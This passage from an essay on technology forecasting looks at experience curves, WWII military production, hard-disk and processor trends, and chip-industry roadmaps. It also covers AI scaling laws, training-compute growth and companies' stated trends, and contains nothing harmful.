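The time trend and the experience curve give different forecasts only if the growth rate of production changes. If production in the example slowed to one doubling every six years, the time trend would still predict a 10% fall in cost each year, but the experience curve would predict only about 5%. Solar power may provide a test of the two. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. They expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the time trend continues, and $12–15 if costs follow an experience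 curve.

Lower costs can also raise production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Nordhaus showed how this can create a misleading experience curve. Suppose experience has no effect on costs, which fall by 5% a year because of advances in other industries. If every 1% cut in price raises sales by 1%, and a growing economy adds another 5% a year, production grows by about 10% a year. Production then doubles about every seven years, and costs fall by about 29% with each doubling. A researcher who compared cost with cumulative production would find a steep experience curve even though experience had no effect on costs.

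### American production in the Second World War

To measure how experience affects cost, researchers need a case in which production rose for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed for the fighting, and a War Department review board wrote that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production rose very fast, levelled off and then fell, so it did not follow the exponential path that makes the effects of time and experience hard to separate.

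For example, the hours of work needed to build each Ford M-20 armoured car kept falling even as monthly output dropped. Ford started making the car in May 1943, reached a peak of 400 a month that September, and was making far fewer by the following spring. Larger monthly output cannot explain the fall in hours, but accumulated experience or the passage of time could.

To separate those two, Lafond and colleagues compared monthly changes in cost with changes in cumulative production. They treated any reduction that continued regardless of a product's own cumulative production as a time trend. They did this for three sets of data:

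| Data | Coverage | Share of cost decline due to time trend | Remainder, due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per unit | 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 33% | 67% |
| Unit costs | 523 military products, each at two dates | 60% | 40% |
| Contract prices | 7 branches of the War Department | 54% | 46% |

Hours of work per unit, for instance, fell by about 6.6% a month. The time trend accounted for 2.2 percentage points and experience for 4.4. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), describes the two effects as similar in size.

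The exact shares are uncertain, especially for contract prices, where the effect of experience disappeared when Lafond and colleagues let each branch have its own time trend. The result also depends on how much experience manufacturers are assumed to have had before the war, but under plausible assumptions the time trend accounts for at most about 70% of the decline. The effect of experience also varied widely between products and was small for some.

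The results support the possibility that forecasts amplify progress. If roughly half of a cost decline depends on production, a forecast that persuades companies to build more factories will speed up the decline by raising production. The other half would have happened without extra production of that product, but it was not necessarily automatic. It could include the effects of wartime research, new machinery and better methods from other industries. Lafond and colleagues had no data on research for individual products.

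The war also does not show what happens without forecasts. Theodore Wright ran American aircraft production, and the government often used his experience curve when it negotiated prices with aircraft makers. A manufacturer could therefore have faced pressure to meet the curve. But most contracts allowed the government to renegotiate the price once actual costs were known, so companies gained little immediate profit by cutting costs. Their main incentive to do so was the chance of further orders.

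### Can more effort make a curve steeper?

Kelly himself gives the clearest example of a company trying to change the pace. By his account, IBM owned the patents on disk drives and was content to increase their density by about 25% a year from 1956 to 1991, which kept its profits high. In the 1980s, competitors began selling smaller disks that improved much faster. In 1990 IBM ordered an increase of 60% a year. IBM and its competitors then spent more on research, and by the late 1990s density was growing by more than 100% a year. Over ten years, density would grow 9-fold at 25% a year and 110-fold at 60%.

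The early history was less steady. According to the Computer History Museum's *2014*, an entry in its timeline of data storage, density grew by 50% a year until 1971 and by about 25% a year for the next two decades. The later rate of 60% was close to the original pace. The museum attributes the slow period to maturing technology and Kelly attributes it to IBM's comfortable position, though both explanations could be true.

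New components are another possible explanation for the acceleration. Grochowski and Halem (2003), in *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems*, write that the trend changed significantly when manufacturers adopted new technologies. One was the magnetoresistive head, which reads data through changes in electrical resistance and can detect much smaller magnetic marks than earlier heads. A more sensitive version followed in 1997, around the time growth reached 100% a year.

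IBM had been working on the new head since 1969, according to Bajorek (2014), who took part in the project and describes it in *Magnetoresistive (MR) Heads and the Earliest MR Head-Based Disk Drives*. The team had a fully working prototype for disk drives in 1983, and IBM started full product development in 1984. Hundreds of people worked on it before the first drive with the new head went on sale in 1990. An order given in 1990 cannot have created a component that took two decades to develop. IBM's managers may well have chosen 60% because they knew the head was ready, in which case the target partly reflected progress that was already coming.

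Effort still mattered, since IBM paid for those two decades of work. Competition may also have made the company use the result more quickly. But the delay between spending and faster progress can be much longer than you would expect from Kelly's story. Hewlett-Packard may also have contributed to the acceleration, because it developed its own version of the head and brought it to market in 1994.

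Kryder guessed that the industry could double the growth rate of disk density for less than twice the research money, but chip makers needed far more research just to keep their growth rate steady. Disk density later stalled, so even if Kryder's estimate was right at the time, it did not stay right.

Regulation can change the pace too. Larry Roberts, who led the design of the early internet, found that the cost of sending data halved every 79 months until the United States deregulated telecommunications around 1993, and every 12 months after that. Optical fibre was coming into use in the same period, so deregulation was probably not the only cause.

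### What materials decide and what money decides

Kelly takes a position between natural law and self-fulfilling prophecy. He thinks the material determines whether a technology has an exponential curve, because the curves start before anyone notices them and stay straight under heavy competition. But money and regulation can change the rate of progress, so he thinks the economy determines how steep the curve is. If the Soviet system had won the Cold War and invented microelectronics, he expects that its engineers would have found the same curve but moved along it more slowly.

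This fits most of the evidence, though Kelly probably understates how common exponential curves are. Nearly all his examples involve making things smaller, such as transistors and magnetic marks, and he contrasts them with steel, which does not become exponentially harder. But Nagy and colleagues also found exponential improvement in ordinary products such as beer and gas pipelines. They disagree partly because Kelly mostly looked for improvements in performance, and a product can get steadily cheaper without performing any better.

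Materials and design also limit how quickly spending can lower a technology's costs. Wind farm builders have installed far more turbines without making installation cheaper, and nuclear power costs rose despite decades of investment. Where extra effort does lower costs, people may have reasons other than a forecast for making it. The US government bought aircraft because it was at war, and IBM was trying to catch up with competitors.

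## Why did some trends stop although the industry believed in them?

Several trends have failed even though a whole industry trusted and paid for them, so belief alone is not enough to keep a trend going. Progress on processor speeds, hard disk prices and some of the chip industry's joint targets fell far short of what the people in charge of the technology had forecast.

These failures don't rule out that belief helps. In the amplification model, growth can collapse because the technology reaches a limit, even while belief is still adding to growth. Under strong self-fulfilment, a trend can also end because people lose confidence in it. The order of events helps to distinguish these two causes. If an industry was still forecasting growth after it had stopped, a loss of confidence is unlikely to have been the cause.

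### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of timed steps it performs per second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. Intel sold a 0.005 GHz chip in 1979 and raised the clock speed of its chips more than 750-fold over the next 25 years, or about 30% a year.

This growth relied on Dennard scaling, a set of rules for shrinking transistors that Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues published in 1974. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to

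C · V² · f

The power a transistor uses when switching is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old size. C falls to 0.7, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. If they also cut the voltage to 0.7, each transistor uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half as much power. Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, so that area gives off no more heat than before, even at the higher speed. But if the voltage stays the same, each transistor uses about as much power as before, and the same area gives off about twice the heat.

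Bohr (2007) wrote in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* that Dennard's scaling rules "became a roadmap" for the industry. Designers went beyond them by doubling clock speed with each generation. About half of the improvement came from faster transistors and the rest from dividing the work into shorter steps. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that heat per unit of chip area rose 30-fold, mainly because of such efforts to gain speed.

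Intel expected clock speeds to keep rising. In February 2001, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001) forecast 20 to 30 GHz by 2010. That August, Otellini (2001, *Keynote Transcript*) told developers that the design of the Pentium 4, then Intel's newest desktop processor, would eventually reach 10 GHz. He said the industry had been "focused religiously" on the next increase in speed for 20 years. The international semiconductor roadmap gave similar figures (Kahng, 2002, *ITRS-2001 Overview*).

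| Forecast | Year forecast | Forecast speed | Intel's fastest desktop chip that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 | 2000 | Over 0.25 GHz | 1.5 GHz |
| Roadmap, 1999 | 2005 | 4.15 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| Roadmap, 2001 | 2005 | 5.2 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| Intel, 2001 | 2010 | 20–30 GHz | Under 4 GHz |
| Roadmap, 2001 | 2016 | 28.8 GHz | Just over 4 GHz |

Intel's 1989 forecast had been much too low, so the company had some reason to be bold in 2001. Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) reports the 1999 roadmap figure, which was nearly right, but the industry raised it in 2001.

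In May 2004 Intel acknowledged that it had hit a "thermal wall" and dropped two planned processors, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004). Running more transistors at ever higher speeds produced too much heat. In October Intel cancelled a 4 GHz Pentium 4, which left the 3.8 GHz version as its fastest. Craig Barrett, Intel's chief executive, told Gibson (2004), in *Intels Barrett*, that the company called this change "the right-hand turn". Top speeds have since grown by only 2–3% a year, and the fastest desktop chips now reach about 6 GHz in short bursts.

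Engineers could not keep lowering the voltage because transistors would leak more current. A transistor turns on at a certain threshold voltage, and the current that leaks through when it is off grows exponentially as that threshold falls. The leakage also depends on the heat energy of the electrons, which does not shrink with the transistor. Horowitz and colleagues found that the voltage had fallen slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometre generation. The insulating layer inside each transistor also leaked significantly once it was less than seven atoms thick, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026).

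The industry had been warned. Dennard described the threshold problem in his original paper. Even Gelsinger calculated, in the paper that forecast clock speeds of 20 to 30 GHz, that existing trends would lead to impossible power consumption, and he recommended putting several processors on one chip. He evidently expected engineers to find a way around the limit, as they had often done before. The same paper correctly forecast a billion transistors on a processor by 2010. Intel was confident of both forecasts and spent heavily on pursuing both, so belief can't explain why one came true and the other was at least five times too high.

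The order of events also suggests that heat stopped the growth in clock speeds. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online comparison of roadmap editions, found that the 2005 edition still had clock speeds growing by 17% a year until 2022. The 2007 edition cut this to about 8% and added power consumption to its list of limits. The official forecast therefore stayed high for at least a year after Intel cancelled its 4 GHz chip. When asked about these editions' optimism, Dennard replied that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game".

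The roadmap's figures were partly targets. Kahng describes a tension between "requirement" and "prediction", and engineers called a requirement with no known solution a "red brick". A missed target is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than a missed prediction. But it is better evidence about whether trends are self-fulfilling, because the industry was trying to meet it.

Belief in rising clock speeds may even have ended the trend sooner. Designers who competed on clock speed divided the work into shorter steps, which let chips run faster but made them hotter, so the chips reached the heat limit earlier.

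### Hard disks

Kryder's law, the trend in disk density, failed soon after Kryder had extended it to 2020. In *After Hard Drives* (2009), Kryder and Kim compared disks with new kinds of memory that might replace them, assuming that disk density would keep growing by about 40% a year, or 40-fold in 11 years. At that rate, a drive with two 2.5-inch disks would hold about 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news report on the study, gives 14 terabytes for the same drive.

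The forecast was far too optimistic. Two-disk drives of this size held about 2 TB in 2020 and cost roughly $60, so a terabyte cost about $30 instead of the predicted $1. The forecast already looked out of reach in 2014, when a single disk typically held 0.5 TB (The Register, 2014). To reach 20 TB per disk by 2020, capacity would have had to grow 85% a year.

Customers had planned by the trend too. Enterprise Storage Forum's *Budgeting for Disk Storage, 2010* describes how organisations based their storage budgets on past falls in cost, although density had been growing much more slowly since 2008. The rate matters a great deal to anyone who has to keep data permanently. If storing an archive costs $100 this year and the cost falls by 40% a year, storing it for ever costs 100/0.4, or $250. If the cost falls by only 10% a year, the total is $1,000. (This ignores interest and running costs.)

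The fall in disk prices began to slow in 2010, according to *Patting myself on back* (2017), on DSHR's Blog. That was before floods in Thailand in October 2011 destroyed 40% of the world's capacity to make disks and prices jumped, so the floods alone don't seem to explain the slowdown. In 2014, long after the floods, storage still cost more than seven times what the old trend of a 40% fall each year implied, which means prices had hardly fallen in four years.

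Physics made denser disks harder to develop. Each magnetic mark consists of tiny grains, and if the grains are too small, ordinary heat can reverse their magnetisation and erase the data. More stable materials solve this but are harder to write to, so manufacturers planned to heat each spot with a laser while writing. They repeatedly postponed their new recording technologies, and in December 2016 DSHR's Blog (2016) reported signs of another delay. Seagate did not ship laser-heated drives in large volumes until 2024.

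Small drives also lost their buyers to flash memory, which stores data on chips. Flash cost nearly ten times as much per gigabyte as disks in 2009, and Kryder and Kim expected it to stop improving before 2020 because chip makers would be unable to print smaller cells. Flash manufacturers stacked the cells in layers instead. As phones and laptops switched to flash, disk makers had less to gain from developing denser small disks.

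Kryder said his industrial partners found the study useful in deciding which technologies to examine. The forecast therefore influenced at least some research, but mostly research on alternatives to the disk. He was also surprised that companies tended to invest in the technologies they knew best, whether or not those had the most potential.

### Joint targets that slipped or disappeared

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints chips with light of a much shorter wavelength than earlier machines used, so it can produce finer patterns. Research began in the mid-1980s. In the late 1990s the industry expected to use EUV in about 2005 or 2006, according to Nanowerk (2014), and the 2001 roadmap listed it as a candidate for 2007. The industry then repeatedly postponed the date. SemiWiki recounts that forecasts made in 2005 put EUV in 2011, and that forecasts a year later put it in 2013. New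 Electronics' *ASML claims EUV sales technology progress* reports that in 2012 the head of TSMC Europe expected to fix the remaining problems within two years. Volume production started in 2019, according to Yen's *EUV lithography*.

Air absorbs EUV light, so the machines have to work in a vacuum. For years the light source was also too weak to print wafers fast enough to be economic. The industry shared a target date and spent billions of dollars, but it did not solve these problems on schedule. Meanwhile, chip makers kept shrinking transistors with the older light source by putting water between the lens and the wafer, and by printing fine patterns in several passes, which cost more.

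But the industry's belief in EUV probably did help it survive. Companies kept paying for it through more than a decade of missed deadlines because they expected to need it, and in 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and contributed to its research. A technology with fewer committed customers might have been abandoned after such delays.

The plan for larger wafers had the same customers behind it and failed completely. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to move from wafers 300 millimetres (mm) across to 450 mm wafers, starting in 2012 (TSMC, 2008). They chose the date by extrapolating from the introduction of 200 mm wafers in 1991 and 300 mm wafers in 2001. The date was in line with "the historical pace of growth", a phrase quoted in MCADCafe's *Intel Samsung Electronics TSMC Reach Agreement 450mm Wafer Manufacturing Transition*.

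The companies later moved their target for volume production to 2018. With IBM and GlobalFoundries, they formed a consortium called G450C, backed by New York State. G450C said that by 2013 equipment makers were delivering more than 25 machines to it. That December, SemiAccurate's *ASML stops 450mm dead* (2013) reported that ASML had stopped work on 450 mm machines. *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017) reports that the consortium quietly closed at the end of 2016. The most advanced factories still use 300 mm wafers.

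A 450 mm wafer is physically possible. It has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm wafer, and supporters expected it to cut costs by 30%, although a cost model cited by Cadence put the saving at 20–25%. Chip makers would have received most of the savings. Equipment makers would have had to redesign their machines for the few companies able to afford a 450 mm factory, and those companies would have needed fewer machines for the same output. The analyst Dan Hutcheson, quoted by DV Hardware, said that equipment makers generally did not want the change after their experience with 300 mm, and that chip sales were growing too slowly to require it.

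In the coordination game described earlier, each supplier gains if both invest, so a trusted forecast can persuade them to invest. But if a supplier expects to lose money even when everyone else invests, convincing it that the others will invest makes no difference. Chip makers could have made the investment profitable by paying the equipment makers more, but evidently they did not value the larger wafers enough. Belief can direct effort toward a target only if the target is physically achievable and someone will pay enough for the result. EUV met both conditions, but solving the physics problems took much longer than planned.

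### Did the end of the roadmap cause the slowdown?

Most of the slowdown in chip progress came before the last edition of the international roadmap appeared in 2016. Clock speeds levelled off in 2004. The cost per transistor stopped falling in about 2011, according to Asterisk, and ASML gave up on 450 mm wafers in 2013. If chips had improved because the industry shared a plan, progress should have slowed after the plan ended. The end of the roadmap cannot have caused these earlier changes, though the slowdown may have made a shared timetable less useful.

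The evidence from transistor density is less clear, because its growth slowed further after 2016 but joint planning continued. The engineering association IEEE runs a successor to the roadmap that ended then, and the successor's lithography chapter, IRDS (2020), still sets out requirements and possible solutions. Chip makers also work directly with suppliers such as ASML. The end of one roadmap is therefore a poor test of what happens when an industry stops coordinating.

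### When a new measure replaces the old one

Intel responded to the heat limit by putting several processors, called cores, on each chip. Shekhar Borkar, a former Intel engineer cited by Data Center Knowledge, regards this as continuing the growth in performance by other means. Whether he is right depends on the program. A higher clock speed makes nearly every calculation faster, but extra cores help only with work that can be divided. If a share s of the work can be divided among n cores, the program runs

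1 / ((1 − s) + s/n)

times as fast, a formula known as Amdahl's law. With s at 90%, eight cores make the program 4.7 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast. For a program that cannot be divided at all, the old trend ended in 2004.

AI is at the other extreme, because training a model consists largely of multiplications that a chip can do at the same time. It therefore benefits from thousands of small cores and from circuits that only multiply. Computing per dollar on Nvidia's data-centre chips kept growing exponentially, although clock speeds hardly rose. Kurzweil had chosen computing per dollar in advance, so he can fairly count this as the same trend, even though it grew more slowly than he expected. A forecaster who predicted clock speed and switched to counting cores after 2004 can't fairly claim that the same trend continued.

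Stacking chips puts more transistors or memory cells in a given area, which continues Moore's 1975 version of the law. But it does not necessarily make each one cheaper, which was the point of the 1965 version. Asterisk gives a price of $120 per gigabyte for the most advanced stacked memory used with AI chips, compared with about $3 for ordinary memory. AI developers pay this because stacked memory delivers data much faster.

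Flash memory also gave laptop buyers faster and sturdier storage than a disk. But it did not make the forecast for 2020 come true, because a terabyte of flash cost about $100 that year.

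## What do AI scaling laws predict, and what do they assume about spending?

Moravec and Kurzweil had to guess from the size of the brain how much computing AI would need. Since 2020, AI developers have had formulas, fitted to real training runs, for how much a model improves with more compute. These scaling laws are much more precise than a comparison with the brain, but they don't predict when anyone will buy the compute.

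### The 2020 formula

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using parameters, which are numbers that developers adjust during training to improve the predictions. Developers measure the model's error, called the loss, on text it has not seen before. They record the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and the loss is the average of −ln p. The loss would be 0.69 if the model always gave the correct token a 50% chance, and 0 if it always gave that token a 100% chance.

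Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When a model was the best size for its compute and had enough text, the loss followed

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

C is compute in petaflop/s-days, and C₀ is a constant of about 310 million. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day. One petaflop/s-day gives a loss of about 2.66, ten give 2.37 and a hundred give 2.11. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute.

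On logarithmic scales, this relation between loss and compute is a straight line. The line held over a 100-million-fold range of compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. The exponent, which sets the line's slope, also differs between experiments. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on machine learning theory, treats a scaling law as a local description of one set of experiments.

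### The 2022 correction

Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A company with a fixed amount of compute can therefore train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text. Developers then built very large models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion, and trained each on about 300 billion tokens.

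This was a mistake. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and estimated the best balance in three ways. They varied the amount of text for models of fixed size, varied the size for fixed amounts of compute, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. All three methods implied that model size and the amount of training text should grow by about the same factor, so with ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times as large and train on about 3.2 times as much text.

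To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla performed better on a wide range of tests and took less compute to run. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is not always the best one, however. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, cites later work in which higher-quality text lowered the best ratio.

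Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the earlier error partly to how Kaplan and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers gradually lower this rate so that the model settles by the end of training. The 2020 study used the same schedule for every model and took its results for shorter training from partway through longer runs, before the models had settled. This made shorter training look less effective than it was. Most of the 2020 study's models were also much smaller than those in the 2022 study.

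Developers believed the 2020 recommendation and used large amounts of compute to follow it, but that did not make it correct. A smaller model trained without following it performed better. In this respect, the recommendation resembles MacKenzie's example of an option formula with an algebraic mistake.

If a developer always balances size and text in the best way, the 2022 formula simplifies to

L = E + K · C^(−κ), where κ = αβ/(α + β)

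With E in the formula, only the part of the loss above E falls by a constant percentage with each tenfold increase in compute. The 11% figure therefore describes the range that Kaplan and colleagues measured. When the loss is close to E, ten times the compute would reduce the total loss by much less, and nobody knows the exact value of E.

### What a lower loss is worth

A scaling law predicts how well a model will predict text, but not what the model will be able to do or how much customers will pay for it.

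In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives the losses of the company's models on a sample of its own code. These losses are not comparable with the 2020 figures, which come from web text. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI started to produce major results in mathematics when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses.

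The loss also leaves out two of the main ways developers now improve models. The first is reinforcement learning, which most models go through after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models attempt tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The second is letting models use more compute at run time by reasoning through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan led the 2020 study and later co-founded Anthropic.

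Loss can be a poor guide to a model's capability. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models on a capability index. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three, 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3.

Researchers have found similar regularities for reinforcement learning and for compute used at run time, but Chien-Ping Lu notes in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that the field has not agreed on a formula for either. The most reliable formula is therefore the one for pretraining, while much of the progress between 2023 and 2025 came from the later stages. In late 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast in the previous two years as in the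 two before. It dated the start of the acceleration to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

Revenue is even harder to predict from the loss. The value of an 11% improvement may depend largely on whether it makes a model reliable enough for work that people pay for.

### Why a scaling law has no dates

A scaling law gives the loss that follows from a certain amount of compute. A time trend gives the loss in a certain year, so it also depends on someone buying the compute by then. If compute grows by a factor g each year, it takes ln 10 / ln g years to grow tenfold. With the 2020 exponent and no change in training methods, the results are as follows:

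| Growth of compute per year | Time to cut the loss by 11% | Fall in loss per year | Time to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 7.7% | 8.6 years |
| 1.4-fold | 6.8 years | 1.7% | 41 years |
| None | Never | 0% | Never |

The first row is close to what has happened. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the growth of compute for leading models at 4.8-fold a year since 2020. The second row is roughly what better chips alone would give. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured a 41% yearly rise in speed per dollar, so a company with a fixed budget could buy about 1.4 times as much compute each year. It would need nearly seven years to get an improvement that leading companies have been getting in less than a year and a half.

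Every row uses the same scaling law, and only the spending differs. People's belief that ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11% has no effect on whether it does. But a forecast that the loss will fall by 8% a year can be self-fulfilling, because companies that believe it may buy five times as much compute each year as the year before. They could also fund research into better training methods, which would lower the loss for a given amount of compute.

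The losses of OpenAI's models show that a trend over time can be uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that they hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He thinks that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from the later stages of training. This is consistent with a scaling law, which doesn't predict that a company will put its compute into pretraining.

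The losses then started to fall quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, found that they fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects important new abilities at a loss of about 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small.

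### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

Epoch AI has estimated where the growth in training compute since 2018 came from. The shares in the last column are based on the logarithms of the factors, because the factors multiply together.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Range (10th–90th percentile) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
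| Longer training runs | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Total training compute | 4.17 | 3.74–4.62 | 100% |

The first three factors multiply to only 3.6 because Epoch AI does not have all three figures for every model. For models with all three, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, which agrees with the total.

Using more chips costs money, and so does a longer run, since the company has to pay for the electricity and cannot use the chips for anything else in the meantime. Nearly three quarters of the growth therefore came from companies' decisions to use more chips or run them for longer. The rest depended on chip makers' progress, but companies had to buy the new chips to benefit from their speed, and newer chips have tended to cost more. Epoch AI has also measured the trend from 2010. It found growth of 4.4-fold a year and attributes most of it to higher spending.

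Longer training runs probably cannot keep adding to compute growth for many more years. Epoch AI estimates that training a model for more than about nine months does not make economic sense, and that leading models will reach this limit around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. If the other two factors kept their pace, compute would then grow about 2.4-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take 2.7 years. To make up the difference, companies would have to increase the number of chips about 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold.

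AI companies are already building faster than before. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. That is faster than the 2.4-fold annual growth that better chips and larger numbers of them have provided together, but slower than the 4.17-fold growth in training compute. Companies can also spread a training run over several data centres. Worldwide, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A single company can exceed that rate for a time by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but the industry as a whole cannot.

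### The trends that AI companies state

Companies publish trends of their own, and some of these rest on much better evidence than others.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) measured the compute used in the largest AI training runs and reported that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. OpenAI selected well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time. Where possible, it counted the operations each system needed. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and a typical rate of use. It expected the results to be accurate to within a factor of two or three. It also extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, close to the pace of Moore's law.

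OpenAI attributed the growth in training compute mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once "and being willing to pay the economic cost of doing so". It expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought it would be wrong to be confident that this would happen soon.

The largest runs in 2018 used chips that had cost a few million dollars. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months for five more years, it would have grown by a factor of about 200,000. Starting from $5 million, the chips for one run would have cost about $1 trillion at 2018 prices, which was OpenAI's figure for the world's yearly spending on computer hardware. Even if computing per dollar had improved by 41% a year, the chips would have cost nearly $200 billion. Carey (2018) warned within two months, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, that such growth would soon become unaffordable.

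The trend broke at about the time OpenAI published it. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found less than one doubling of compute between 2018 and 2021, where the trend implied about ten. The choice of systems explains part of the break. Epoch AI leaves out two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, because they used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Epoch AI also suggests, without much confidence, that growth slowed when the largest runs started to need big dedicated groups of chips.

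Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made broader claims in *Three Observations*, published in February 2025. The first is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". This resembles a scaling law. With an exponent of 0.05, three successive tenfold increases in compute reduce a loss of 100 to 89, 79 and then 71, so the loss falls almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. But Altman replaces the loss with intelligence, which he does not define or measure, and he includes the compute used to run the model, for which there is no agreed formula.

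His second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He calls this trend "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's law, which he puts at a doubling every 18 months. His evidence is that OpenAI's price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is much faster than tenfold a year, but it is one comparison between two of the company's own products, and a seller can lower its price by accepting less profit as well as by cutting its costs.

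In his third observation, Altman says that the economic value of each further step in intelligence grows so quickly that he sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". His argument depends on this claim because, if intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, each equal step costs ten times as much as the last. He offers no data for the claim, and he runs a company that depends on investors agreeing with him, so it is better treated as a sales claim than as a measured trend.

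Nvidia has a similar interest in saying that its chips improve faster than Moore's law. The 1,000-fold gain behind Huang's law is a sales claim that exaggerates a real trend. Even on a like-for-like comparison, Nvidia's chips improved faster than a doubling every two years.

OpenAI and Anthropic published measured losses in late 2026, and both attached proposals to them. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, that they will not cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better. If they did, the forecast of new abilities at a loss of 0.70 could become self-defeating, because it would have helped persuade companies to delay reaching that loss. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, and he prefers to combine tests of finished models with other safeguards. IT之家 reported that Sam McCandlish,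 another Anthropic co-founder, said, also in late 2026, that compute tracks progress less closely than outsiders had expected because many of the recent gains come from better algorithms.

### Does AI have its own Moore's law?

The chip industry's roadmap set a pace for many companies at once. Lu argues that AI scaling needs a shared expectation of this kind, for improvements in efficiency. Lu separates the calculation that a model's design requires, called logical compute, from the energy it takes to carry it out:

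energy = logical compute / efficiency

Each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, so the energy needed rises steeply unless efficiency improves in chips, number formats, model design or software. With the exponent that Lu uses, 0.063, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 60,000 times as much compute.

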